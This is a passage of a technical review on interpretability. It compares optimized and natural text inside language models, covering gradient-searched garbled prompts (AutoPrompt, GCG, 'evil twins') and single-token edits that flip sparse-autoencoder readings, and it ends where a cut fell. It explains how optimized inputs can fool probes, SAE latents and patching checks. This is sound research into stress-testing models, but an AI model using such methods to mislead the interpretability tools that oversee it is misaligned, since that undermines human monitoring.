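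MACO's constraint shares a weakness with a limit on mean cross-entropy, because it fixes only a summary of the image and leaves everything else free. An image with natural magnitudes and random phases would satisfy it perfectly. Fel and colleagues warn that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network, and that revealing a false cue the network relies on may require an unnatural image.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) reruns the layer check. Its search starts from a photograph $x_0$ and maximizes

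$$f(x) - \lambda\, \lVert h(x) - h(x_0) \rVert$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at an earlier layer, so the penalty grows as the network's internal state moves away from its state on the photograph. (The search also applies the same random crops and noise to both images.) Conventional visualizations did badly on the check, as before. The accentuated images did so well that their activations correlated more strongly with those of natural photographs of the class than the photographs' did with one another.

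That is a real improvement, but the method starts from a natural image and penalizes almost the same quantity that the check measures, which makes the check less informative. The penalty seems to matter more than the starting point, since with $\lambda = 0$ the images drifted toward conventional visualizations. A very large $\lambda$ kept early layers natural but lowered the scores in later ones, presumably because the image could no longer change enough to show the target class.

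Images could also mislead even when the network's internal state was natural. When the researchers maximized "school bus" starting from a photograph of an iguana, the search added features of a bus, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. To avoid being misled, they recommend a map of the regions that already mattered in the photograph. In their test, people predicted strong activations with 58.4 percent accuracy when shown accentuated images, 55.9 percent with dataset examples and 50.3 percent with no explanation. They report a significant advantage (p = 0.021), which is hard to reconcile with standard errors of about 5 points on each figure.

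In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adjust a synthetic image until the values in each channel of several layers have the same distribution as on photographs related to the target, instead of maximizing the unit's activation. For units inside the network, they also weight each activation by its estimated contribution to the target. In their example, a unit that detects ears tends to be active on images where background channels are active too, and the weighting keeps the background out of the synthetic image. The layer check could use the same weighting to ignore backgrounds such as sofas and lawns.

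ResNet-50, the target network, assigned 99.9 percent of VITAL's images to the intended class, compared with 29.4 percent of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model, recognized 66.6 percent of VITAL's images and 12.9 percent of MACO's. Fel and colleagues had reported much better results for MACO. When it targeted a similar network, six other classifiers recognized between 82 and 97 percent of its images. They used larger images and different test models, so MACO's performance evidently depends a lot on the setup. VITAL also scores well partly because its images copy statistics from photographs of the right class. If those photographs all show cows on grass, the method is unlikely to reveal that the unit responds only to grass.

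The newest approach samples images instead of optimizing them. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that the best-scoring image under a penalty is usually unlike any typical image. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never occur. They therefore apply the sampling rule from the previous section to images, with an image generator as the prior.

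They compared 100 features of the image model DINOv3. Four human raters gave the sampled images an average of 2.92 out of 4 for interpretability, against 1.92 for MACO's, at nearly the same average activation (16.20 and 16.51). Stronger activation therefore can't explain the better ratings, though it could for ADAPT. But the generator may add realistic details unrelated to the feature, which is why Fel and colleagues avoided learned priors. Zhou and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior can also miss unnatural evidence that the model uses.

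### Moving the check to text

The layer check is harder to apply to text than to images. Inception-V1 receives every image at the same size, so each of the 802,816 values in its largest layer has a counterpart in any other image. A 12-token optimized text and a 40-token passage don't line up this way, and even their fifth tokens need not be related. Averaging over positions would handle the difference in length but could hide a single strange token, as mean cross-entropy does. It seems better to compare activations at the token where the feature is most active. In models such as Pythia and Gemma, that token's activations can depend on everything before it, though they don't show separately how the model processed the earlier tokens.

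The choice of token also matters because, in early layers, a token's activations probably depend mostly on which token it is. An optimized text that ends in "example" would then resemble natural text ending in "example" even if the eleven tokens before it were gibberish. To control for this, a researcher could put the same ending after random tokens and measure how closely its activations resemble those from natural text. The optimized text should score clearly higher.

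ImageNet's labels also determined which photographs were grouped together. An SAE latent has no labels, so the obvious reference group is natural text that activates it to a similar level. If the latent responds to several unrelated things, the texts in that group won't resemble one another much. This lowers the baseline $r_{\text{same}}$, so strange text passes more easily. Sorting the natural texts by topic or triggering phrase first would make the test stricter, though if the groups are too narrow, legitimate but unfamiliar triggers will fail.

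Optimized texts often activate a feature more strongly than any natural text does, so there are no natural texts with similar activations to compare them with. EPO's range of fluency weights helps because it also produces texts with weaker activations. For the "example" neuron, one could compare the text with an activation of 7.34 to natural sentences near that value, then see how the internal state changes in the text that reaches 10.13 with the same final phrase. Comparing human and machine-generated prompts requires the same choices about length and position, although those prompts share an intended output.

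## Human and machine-generated prompts compared inside language models

Researchers have run similar checks on language models, mostly by comparing readable prompts with garbled ones that have the same effect. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) found that the two kinds of prompt activate largely different neurons. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) also found clear differences, but disabling the activations that differed most impaired both kinds of prompt about equally. Different activations are therefore weak evidence that a prompt produces its output in a different way.

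### Neuron overlap in OPT

Kervadec and colleagues had two of Meta's OPT models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, complete facts using three sets of prompts. After "Lavoisier Island" and a prompt about continents, the model should predict "Antarctica". People wrote the first set, which included "belongs to the continent of". AutoPrompt, the gradient-guided search described earlier, produced the second set by searching for five-token prompts that made the right answers more probable. One of its prompts for continents, "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", beat the English version. The third set consisted of continuous prompts, each made of five embeddings that an optimizer could adjust freely, so they did not have to match real tokens.

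| Prompt type | Accuracy, OPT-350m | Perplexity, OPT-350m | Accuracy, OPT-1.3b | Perplexity, OPT-1.3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29.5% | 600 | 28.8% | 400 |
| AutoPrompt | 43.4% | 40,900 | 46.1% | 30,300 |
| Continuous | 54.9% | – | 58.0% | – |

A perplexity of 600 is about 6.4 nats per token, and 40,900 is about 10.6. Even the human prompts are close to the 6-nat limit that Thompson and colleagues set for Pythia, slightly above it in the smaller model and almost exactly at it in the larger one. This is probably because each text is very short and starts with a name.

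To compare the prompts internally, Kervadec and colleagues looked at the neurons in each layer's feed-forward part, which processes every token separately after the attention step. They counted a neuron as active for a prompt if its value was above zero for more than 20 percent of the subjects (the islands, people and so on). If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of active neurons for two prompts on the same task, the overlap is

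$$100 \times \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose each prompt activates 1,000 neurons and they have 400 in common. Together they activate 1,600 different neurons, so the overlap is 25.

The average overlap between two prompts of the same type was 33 to 66, depending on the type and the model. For prompts of different types, it was 13 to 26 and tended to be higher in the larger model. A linear classifier could also use the activations from any single layer to distinguish any two types, even on tasks it had not seen in training.

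The gap in overlap is large, but much of the high overlap within each type may come from similar tokens. Human prompts for the same task are close paraphrases, so they tend to share words. Within each type, the similarity of two prompts' embeddings correlated with their neuron overlap at between 0.65 and 0.89. A fairer baseline would be two human prompts with no words in common, or a human prompt and a shuffled copy of another.

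The published pseudocode also compares every prompt with itself, which always gives an overlap of 100. If the reported averages include these self-comparisons, they inflate the figures within types but not those between types. With nine prompts per task, one comparison in nine would be a self-comparison. Excluding these would lower a reported 33 to about 25, which is no higher than the top of the range for different types. The upper figure of 66 would fall much less.

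The outputs weren't matched, either. AutoPrompt's prompts were right far more often than the human ones, so the model must often have given different answers, and some of the difference in activations may come from those answers. However, when human prompts were compared with AutoPrompt's, overlap in activations correlated only weakly with whether two prompts gave the same answer (0.01 in the smaller model and 0.13 in the larger one). Among human prompts, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.60.

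### The claim about a linguistic circuit

Kervadec and colleagues suggest that only natural prompts recruit "a genuinely linguistic circuit". To reach this conclusion, they selected neurons that were among the 20 percent most often active for one type of prompt and among the 20 percent least often active for both other types. They also required a large gradient, meaning that a small change in the neuron's value should noticeably change the probability of the model's top prediction. This left very few neurons for the two types of prompt that consist of real tokens:

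| Neurons typical of | OPT-350m | OPT-1.3b |
|---|---|---|
| Human prompts | 14 | 6 |
| AutoPrompt | 4 | 4 |
| Continuous prompts | 58 | 238 |

They then ran the models on Wikipedia text and listed the 500 tokens that most activated each neuron. In the smaller model, the neurons typical of human prompts responded most to words such as "why", "noticed" and "really". Those typical of AutoPrompt responded most to programming terms such as "handler", "iterator" and "json", and those typical of continuous prompts to punctuation, symbols and code fragments. In the larger model, AutoPrompt's neurons responded to more ordinary words, including "extreme", "early" and "complex", but still to few function words or inflected verbs.

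Looser thresholds gave similar results, so the pattern doesn't depend on these exact neurons. But the selection removes every neuron that human and machine-generated prompts share, so it could not find a circuit that both use to retrieve facts. The method can show that some neurons favor one type of prompt, but not that machine-generated prompts fail to use the circuit that human prompts use.

The token lists are also noisy. One neuron's list included "magikarp", "minecraft" and "bitcoin", and Kervadec and colleagues warn that rare tokens can dominate. They describe the analysis as preliminary and find it puzzling that neurons for code fragments would help a model name the right continent. Those neurons may not help much. A gradient estimates the effect of a small change, and nobody switched the neurons off to see whether the answers got worse.

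As a control, Kervadec and colleagues ran AutoPrompt on untrained copies of OPT-1.3b, and the resulting prompts had zero accuracy in nearly every case. Whatever makes the garbled prompts work must therefore come from training, not from the network's architecture alone.

### Prompts with matched outputs

Melamed and colleagues avoided unmatched outputs by using their earlier evil-twins search, which looks for a garbled prompt that makes the model's replies to a natural prompt as probable as possible. They ran it on 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Pythia, Qwen and SmolLM families. They also trained a small model on children's stories with whole words as tokens, so that the optimized prompts would contain no word fragments. They kept only pairs with a KL divergence of 10 or less. This left between 532 and 1,156 of the 1,200 prompts for each open model,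 so the results describe only the prompts for which the search worked.

The optimized prompts used rarer tokens than the natural ones, and their tokens were spread more evenly over the vocabulary. On a scale where 1 means every token is equally common, the optimized prompts for Pythia-1.4B scored 0.93 and the natural prompts 0.80. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models learn less about rare tokens during training, which may make these tokens produce stronger signals in the search.

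To see which tokens mattered, they removed each one in turn and measured how far the model's replies shifted:

$$s_i = d_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{-i})$$

Here $p_{-i}$ is the prompt without token $i$. One or two tokens usually had most of the influence. In the natural prompt "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the final period scored 14.8, "Tom" 7.7 and "played" 2.1. In its optimized counterpart, which begins "Bee Squeak Dickie" and ends "waved glanced dancers.", the period scored 16.2, "Bee" 2.8 and "dancers" 0.7.

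With both the optimized prompt and natural prompts, the model appears to ignore nearly everything except a punctuation mark. Someone who studied only the optimized prompt might take this as a sign of exploitation. The pattern probably arises because, without the period, the model has to finish the sentence before it can start the next one.

For the internal comparison, they took the last token's activations at each layer and ranked the dimensions by how much their averages differed:

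$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^{\text{natural}}_{i,j} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} h^{\text{optimized}}_{i,j}$$

$h_{i,j}$ is the value of dimension $j$ on prompt $i$. A probe, here a simple linear classifier, then distinguished the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy using only the top few dimensions. Its accuracy at separating natural prompts from other natural prompts was close to chance, as it should be.

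The probe may partly detect which token comes last. In one pair of prompts for Pythia-1.4B, the natural prompt ended in a period and the optimized one ended in "?).", which is a single token for that model. To rule this out, both prompts in each pair would have to end in the same token. Even then, a successful probe would show only that the activations contain information about the kind of prompt, not that the model uses it.

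### Zeroing the dimensions that differ

Removing or changing a token often stops a garbled prompt from working. Melamed and colleagues expected the same fragility inside the model, with optimized prompts depending more than natural ones on the dimensions that distinguish the two. To test this, they set the top dimensions at a layer to zero and counted how many of the model's ten most probable next tokens stayed in the top ten.

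This did more damage than zeroing randomly chosen dimensions. But in most layers of each model, the damage was about the same for natural and optimized prompts, which contradicted the hypothesis. The exceptions were mainly the first and last layers of some models. The researchers' group at George Washington University summarizes the result in *Intriguing properties of language models* under the heading "No causally distinct subspace".

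The dimensions that Melamed and colleagues zeroed affected the output for both kinds of prompt, so there is no sign that optimized prompts rely on a set of dimensions that natural prompts can do without. The probe alone could easily have suggested that they do. In the earlier three-number example, a probe could perfectly separate natural text from text that raises $x_2$ just by reading $x_2$, even though nothing later in the model uses it.

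The experiment still doesn't establish that the differences are harmless. Suppose a dimension averages 10 on natural prompts and 14 on optimized ones. Setting it to zero may make the output collapse in both cases because later layers depend on a value of around 10, whether or not the extra 4 has any effect. To test the extra 4, a researcher would lower the value from 14 to 10 on the optimized prompts and see whether the output changes.

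The ranking makes this problem worse because it doesn't account for the usual size of each dimension's values. A dimension that averages 500 on natural prompts and 520 on optimized ones would outrank a dimension that is always 0 on natural prompts and always 3 on optimized ones, even though the second dimension separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly. Zeroing a value near 500 would probably disturb the model on any input. Scaling each difference by the dimension's normal variation would select dimensions that are more specific to one kind of prompt, which might change the result.

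### Where the two kinds of prompt converge

Melamed and colleagues also compared the two prompts in each pair at every layer of the model. They converted the last token's activations at that layer into a next-token prediction, as though the layer were the final one, and computed the KL divergence between the two prompts' predictions.

In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few layers. Base models, which have not had this extra training, tended to show larger differences from the start but the same late convergence. Inception-V1 also processed the synthetic images more like photographs only toward the end of the network.

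The convergence is expected, since the search selects prompts that produce similar outputs. How late it happens is more informative. The early similarity may mean little, because early activations depend mostly on the last token, and both prompts often end in punctuation.

The divergence in the middle layers is hard to judge without a baseline, because two ordinary paraphrases might diverge just as much there. In the earlier evil-twins experiments, garbled prompts often matched the original prompt's effect on the output more closely than sensible paraphrases did, so there is no reason to assume that paraphrases would stay close together inside the model. Running human paraphrases through the same layers would provide that baseline.

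### Damaging natural prompts in the same way

A later study that Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni worked on, *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina et al., 2024), makes the two kinds of prompt look much more alike. The researchers had Pythia-6.9B continue fragments of Wikipedia text, then used a variant of GCG to find garbled 10-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations. They damaged both prompts in each of the resulting 208 pairs in the same ways.

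| Test | Optimized prompts | Natural prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that still worked with some tokens removed | 73.2% | over 99.5% |
| Average number of tokens removed | 2.6 of 10 | 23.8 of 39 |
| Similarity of the continuation after shuffling all tokens | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Similarity after shuffling all but the last token | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The similarity score is BLEU, which compares short word sequences and equals 1 for identical texts. Shuffling almost completely ruined both kinds of prompt. The natural prompts could lose a larger share of their tokens, but they were about four times as long, so they had more tokens to spare.

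In both human and machine-generated prompts, the last token was the hardest to remove or replace. Within the machine-generated prompts, most pairs of neighboring tokens never occur in Pythia's training data. But the pair formed by a prompt's last token and the first token of its fluent continuation was about as common as pairs in natural text.

Rakotonirina and colleagues sorted the remaining tokens by how many substitutes left the continuation unchanged. Some were fillers, which hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string of fragments changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. The keyword evidently had something close to its normal meaning, despite the nonsense around it.

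This is compatible with the low neuron overlap in OPT, because Rakotonirina and colleagues changed tokens and watched the output without comparing activations. Two prompts can fail under the same kinds of token changes and still activate different neurons. But the result weakens the case for treating strange text as a separate language with its own mechanisms. A researcher who finds that an optimized text depends on one keyword and the last token should make the same kinds of changes to a natural text before drawing any conclusion.

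### Random and shuffled controls

Most of these comparisons have only two groups, so they can't separate the effect of the optimizer from the effect of broken grammar or unusual words. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, added random strings as a third group. They searched for 20-token prompts that made chat models such as LLaMA 2 reproduce a given sentence. The optimized prompts had an average surprise of 11.7 nats per token under LLaMA 2, which made them almost exactly as disfluent as random tokens (11.6) and far less fluent than natural prompts (4.1).

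When Cherepanova and Zou plotted the last token's activations in the final layer, however, the optimized, random and natural prompts formed three separate clusters. It is therefore hard to understand why the probes of Melamed and colleagues did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from random ones. Random strings should be at least as easy to recognize as optimized ones, unless they were made in a way that kept something from the natural prompts, such as the last token.

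The clusters also have simpler explanations than a special way of processing gibberish. All the natural prompts consisted of "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target, so their shared wording would make them cluster together. The optimized and random prompts should differ in the final layer regardless of how earlier layers had processed them, because the final layer's activations determine the next token. After an optimized prompt, the model was about to produce a particular sentence, while after a random one it typically objected that the question made no sense.

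Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, used a stricter control. They took short passages and searched for garbled versions from which two models could reconstruct the originals. Each search started from the passage's own words, shuffled and mixed with special characters, and this starting string was the control. They then asked other models plain English questions about the passages. The table shows average accuracy for five models not used in the search.

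| Passage | Questions about invented facts | Simple math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with special characters | 54% | 27% |
| Optimized string | 80% | 54% |

Keywords alone explain a good part of the performance, since models could still answer about half the factual questions from the shuffled passages. The optimized strings did much better, so the search must have added or preserved something besides keywords, and other models could use it too. The strings also kept many of the original words, and the search worked much less well when Duan and colleagues banned those words.

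Duan and colleagues also found that the activations for a garbled passage moved closer to those for its original when a question about the passage followed. They conclude that the question helps models work out the correct arrangement of the keywords. That may be right, but adding the same question to any two passages would probably make their activations more similar. Repeating the measurement with an unrelated passage would show how much of the change comes from the shared question.

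Comparisons of optimized text could borrow controls from other recent work. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ordered and shuffled text at an identical last token by removing the final period from each passage, shuffling the words and putting the period back. This control would address the main weakness of the probes that read only the last token.

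Shuffling a prompt's tokens can by itself change the activations considerably. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) measures roughly how many independent directions are needed to describe how a prompt's token activations vary. In a Llama model, shuffled prompts needed more directions than the originals. A difference between optimized and natural text may therefore reflect only broken word order.

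*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) separates word meaning from sentence structure by using lists of real words with no sentence structure and "jabberwocky" sentences, which are grammatical but have invented content words. If an optimized text's activations resembled those for the word lists, its lack of grammar would be enough to explain them. If they resembled those for neither the word lists nor the jabberwocky sentences, the case for an effect specific to the optimizer would be stronger.

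### From matched outputs to matched features

None of these experiments compares a model's activations on fluent optimized text with its activations on natural text. Nando Tezoh and colleagues come closest, since their sampler produces readable questions, but they evaluated the questions and answers without comparing activations. We therefore don't know how much of the difference in activations would disappear if the optimized prompts were fluent. EPO could help answer this, because a single run produces texts for the same feature at several levels of fluency.

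The late agreement that Melamed and colleagues found may not occur with text optimized to activate a feature. A prompt optimized to reproduce a natural prompt's output has to agree with that prompt at the end of the model, even if the two differ in the middle layers. Optimizing for a feature only requires a high value at one point in the middle and does not constrain the output, so nothing would make the activations converge in the later layers. The ablation result from the same study might not carry over either, because the study used prompts that had already changed the output as intended, whereas text that raises a feature through a disconnected direction may not change the output at all.

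A comparable experiment for a feature would start with natural and optimized texts that end in the same token and activate the feature equally. A researcher would find the dimensions at the feature's layer that differ most between the two sets, relative to their normal variation. They would then set the optimized text's values on those dimensions to the natural texts' average while holding the feature's activation fixed. If the output hardly changed, the differences would be mostly irrelevant to it. If the output changed a lot, some of the optimized text's effect would come from activations other than the feature, even if the feature's activation and the text's fluency looked normal.

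## Small input changes that alter sparse autoencoder readings

When a search maximizes an SAE latent, the latent's value comes from the SAE's encoder, a separate network that the language model never uses, so a high value may reflect the encoder more than the model. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that changing one token of a text often changed most of the top latents, although the model still seemed to represent the text's general subject.

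### Changing one token

The study covered Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with SAEs of about 16,000 to 131,000 latents. For each combination of model, SAE and text collection, the researchers chose 200 pairs of unrelated short texts, such as a business headline and a sports headline. They appended "The previous sentence is about" to each text and recorded the latents' values at the end of that phrase, where the model's activations should reflect the topic.

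They compared two readings $z$ and $z'$ by the overlap between their most active latents,

$$\frac{|I_k(z) \cap I_k(z')|}{k}$$

where $I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ most active latents and $k$ is the number active on the unrelated text. A version of GCG then searched for the most effective replacement at each position in turn, and the results are averages over positions.

In the main test, on layer 30 of Gemma 2 9B, replacing one token reduced a text's overlap with its own original reading from 100 percent to between 20 and 30 percent. Each text had been paired with an unrelated text whose reading overlapped with its own by less than 30 percent, so the changed text's reading was about as far from the original as the unrelated text's. When the researchers instead tried to move the reading toward the unrelated text, the overlap with that text nearly doubled. They could also switch more than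 60 percent of the individual latents they selected, and about 90 percent when they were trying to turn an active latent off. They consistently failed to turn on the latents with the lowest values, many of which probably never activate on any input.

One sentence strongly activated a latent for verbs such as "hurled" and "fled". Changing "several times" to "Mesozoic times" near the start of the sentence turned the latent off at "hurled", ten words later.

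### How far did the model itself move?

Li and colleagues conclude that the changes hardly affected the model's own activations. Their main evidence is from linear probes, each trained to detect one broad property, such as whether a headline is about business. The probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often on the changed texts, and in several cases no more often. The researchers also read the model's summaries of the texts, which rarely reflected the inserted tokens.

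This shows that the general subject survived, not that the activations barely moved. A probe reads one direction, and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions per token. The encoder is also linear until its final step, so if the activations change by $\Delta x$, a latent's raw value changes by exactly

$$\Delta z_i = w_i \cdot \Delta x$$

where $w_i$ is the direction the encoder reads. A latent close to its threshold can switch on or off after a tiny change, but some latents moved much further than that. When "estate" replaced "bounce" in "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut", one latent rose from 9,715th place to 9th. The activations must have moved appreciably along that latent's encoder direction. The study reports neither the total distance they moved nor the change in the model's next-token probabilities, so it leaves open how much of this movement the model used.

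Some replacements also changed the meaning. "Federated sales decline in August" became "Federated defenses decline in August", and its overlap with a headline about a runner rose from 27.1 to 61.3 percent. An accurate SAE might well show a shift toward sport here. Li and colleagues assume that texts one token apart have similar meanings, which is doubtful for headlines of five to ten tokens.

### What the encoder reads and the decoder writes

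An SAE's reading can change in a way that matters little to the model, partly because the encoder reads a latent along one direction and the decoder writes it along another. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured the cosine similarity between these two directions. It averaged about 0.8 in SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, fell to about 0.55 in the early layers, and was much lower throughout Llama 3.1 8B.

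Even when the encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, a text can raise the latent considerably without moving the activations along the decoder direction. If both directions have length 1, the encoder direction is $0.8d + 0.6u$, where $d$ is the decoder direction and $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to it. A text that moves the activations by 10 units along $u$ alone raises the latent by 6.

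*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) calls this mismatch "natural and benign" because the encoder only determines when a latent fires, while the decoder represents the concept. That is reasonable for ordinary text, which the encoder was trained on. But the encoder may mostly learn which latents to keep inactive. When *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) replaced a trained encoder with a random one, nearly all of the roughly 16,000 latents became active. Training does not teach the encoder to keep latents inactive on text that nobody writes.

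One remedy, used in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), is to force the encoder and decoder to share their directions, though this may make reconstruction less accurate. Each latent would then be read and written along the same direction, but different latents would still overlap.

### How small overlaps add up

A layer with 3,584 dimensions can't hold 131,000 directions at right angles to one another, so the latents have to overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading along one feature's direction $v_j$ as

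$$v_j \cdot x = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference from other active features whose directions overlap with $v_j$.

Weakly active features can also add up to interference, as the ten strongly active features did in the earlier example. If 20 unrelated features each have a value of 2 and an overlap of 0.1 with the encoder direction, each contributes 0.2, and the latent reaches $20 \times 0.2 = 4$ even though its own trigger is absent.

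Small contributions rarely add up to a large total in ordinary text, because their signs are mixed. Twenty contributions of 0.2 with random signs typically add up to about $0.2\sqrt{20}$, or 0.9, which a threshold of 1 would usually suppress. A search that maximizes the total favors contributions that are all positive, and twenty of those add up to 4. The latents in the Gemma SAEs output zero below their threshold and the full value above it, so the output would be 4.

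Overlap causes no trouble between latents that are never active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore measure the effective interference between two latents as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\;\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$$

which is their overlap multiplied by the average product of their values over the data. In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, they found that constrained designs selectively reduced the overlap among latents that fire together. Latents that never fire together can keep a large overlap at no cost during training. An optimizer can then combine them.

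Their analysis also suggests a way to detect interference. In the example, the 20 features already account for the activations completely, so a latent value of 4 would make the SAE add a feature to its reconstruction that isn't in the activations. An encoder computes all its values in one pass and doesn't correct for this, but a researcher could keep the latents that fired and solve for the values that best reconstruct the activations. The falsely active latent should then drop to about zero, provided the dictionary has latents for the other 20 features.

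### Interference as a cause of adversarial sensitivity

Researchers had already proposed interference between features as one reason tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. It found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to tiny input changes as superposition formed.

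Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea in small networks that passed evidence about several classes through a narrow layer. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 percent for two classes to 11.1 percent for eight. The directions of the successful changes closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

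The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. With ten classes in a two-dimensional final layer, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well (correlation 0.89), but with ten dimensions the correlation was 0.16. Average overlap also fell from 0.61 to 0.12, yet accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 percent. Stevinson and colleagues cite these accuracies to argue that vulnerability is more than a lack of capacity. But removing most of the overlap in the final layer also hardly protected the classifier, presumably because attacks could exploit earlier layers or other weaknesses. The researchers themselves say superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

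Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In the last stage of the image network ResNet-18, clean images activated 126 SAE latents on average, and images altered by a multi-step attack activated 351. Many small interfering activations would produce such an increase. However, a weaker, single-step attack left the count at 128, and an SAE trained on clean photographs might activate more latents on any unfamiliar image.

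Gorton and Lewis also found that training toy networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reproduced this and proposes that the networks stop representing features that an attack can easily disrupt. In a dataset with 30 strong and 70 weak features, the networks dropped all the weak features and kept all the strong ones. The setup made this likely, because the attacks could change an input by about 1 unit and no weak feature exceeded 0.2.

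None of these studies breaks down a language model latent's value into contributions from other features, which would be the direct test for optimized text.

### Comparing the latent, the activations and the output

A simpler check is to alter a natural text and record how the latent, the model's whole activation at that layer, and the model's next-token probabilities each change. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) similarly separates decoder directions, activation patterns and effects on the output when it compares latents.

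The comparison needs natural edits as a baseline. In 3,584 dimensions, a change of length 100 in a random direction moves a latent with an encoder direction of length 1 by about 1.7, whereas a change straight along that direction moves it by 100. If a latent moves a lot while the whole activation moves little, the change must therefore be well aligned with the latent's encoder direction. A genuine trigger can also produce a well-aligned change, so the sizes alone aren't enough to identify one. It also helps to check whether the activations moved along the decoder direction or only along the part of the encoder direction perpendicular to the decoder direction. Movement along the decoder direction can still come from interference, and solving for the best latent values helps detect this.

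The size of the output change can mislead in both directions. In the example with 20 features, those features may change the output considerably even if the latent's own direction contributes nothing. A small change may also be normal for the latent. Liu and Deng switched off latents that promote a clear group of related words, which changed the model's score for each latent's top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For other latents active on the same token, with decoder directions of the same length, the median was 0.02 to 0.13. They tested the first group where it was most active and don't report matching the second group's activation values, so differences in activation may explain part of the gap. Even so, a latent can evidently be active and have little effect on the output.

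Another test would be to run the optimized text through a second SAE trained from a different random start. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that latents that reappear across training runs carry most of the information relevant to the model's predictions, while those that don't have weak effects and respond mainly to rare surface forms. If the text strongly activates a latent in one SAE but not its close counterpart in another, the high activation probably depends on the first SAE's encoder.

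The SAE can also leave out information the model uses. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) found that replacing a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction made models less responsive to optimized text.

### Does fluent text avoid the problem?

Many of the replacements Li and colleagues found are obviously out of place. One headline became "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views", with a programming term in the middle. A limit on how surprising any single token can be would reject such cases, but a limit on the mean surprise across tokens might not. "Federated defenses decline in August" would probably pass either limit.

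In the test that comes closest to varying fluency, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap with the original reading was 66 to 73 percent, depending on the model and SAE, so even fluent, unoptimized edits replaced about 30 percent of the top latents. But these edits never switched any of the selected individual latents on or off.

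This test changes two things at once, because the synonyms were fluent and hadn't been selected for their effect. The search tried up to 2,000 candidates and kept the best, whereas the synonym figure is an average over 50. Searching among synonyms alone, or adding a fluency penalty to the original search, would separate the effect of fluency from that of selection.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the synonym result. It studied SAEs for GPT-2 that keep only the $k$ highest-scoring latents, and checked which latents stayed active when a text was paraphrased. In the larger of two SAEs, latents active at least half the time stayed active in 95.6 percent of cases, but rare ones in only 58.5 percent. The latents closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1 percent of cases, and those furthest above it in 0.6 percent. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128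 improved reconstruction but lowered the rate at which rare latents stayed active from 64.5 to 49.7 percent. Some rare latents may track particular wording, and those should drop out when the wording changes.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports related instability when an adjective is added to a noun, in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

SAE readings can be unstable even on fluent text, but the readings that change under ordinary paraphrasing mostly involve latents near the activation cutoff. Optimized text usually pushes its latent far above the cutoff, so paraphrasing seldom turns it off. The risk with optimized text is that a latent activates without its trigger, and paraphrasing natural text doesn't test for this because the trigger is still present. To test for it, a researcher could run the search at several fluency weights and, at each weight, measure how much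 of the latent's value comes from overlap with other features.

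## Patching experiments that activate pathways natural text leaves unused

Patching a single direction, instead of all the activations at a layer, can change a model's output through a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary text. This weakens activation patching as a safeguard against misleading text, because a high feature value that should fail the test for having no effect on later layers may pass it. Makelov and colleagues explained how this happens and found an example in GPT-2. Other researchers have since disputed whether the effect is an illusion, and the newest work attributes much of it to how the direction was chosen.

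### Patching along one direction

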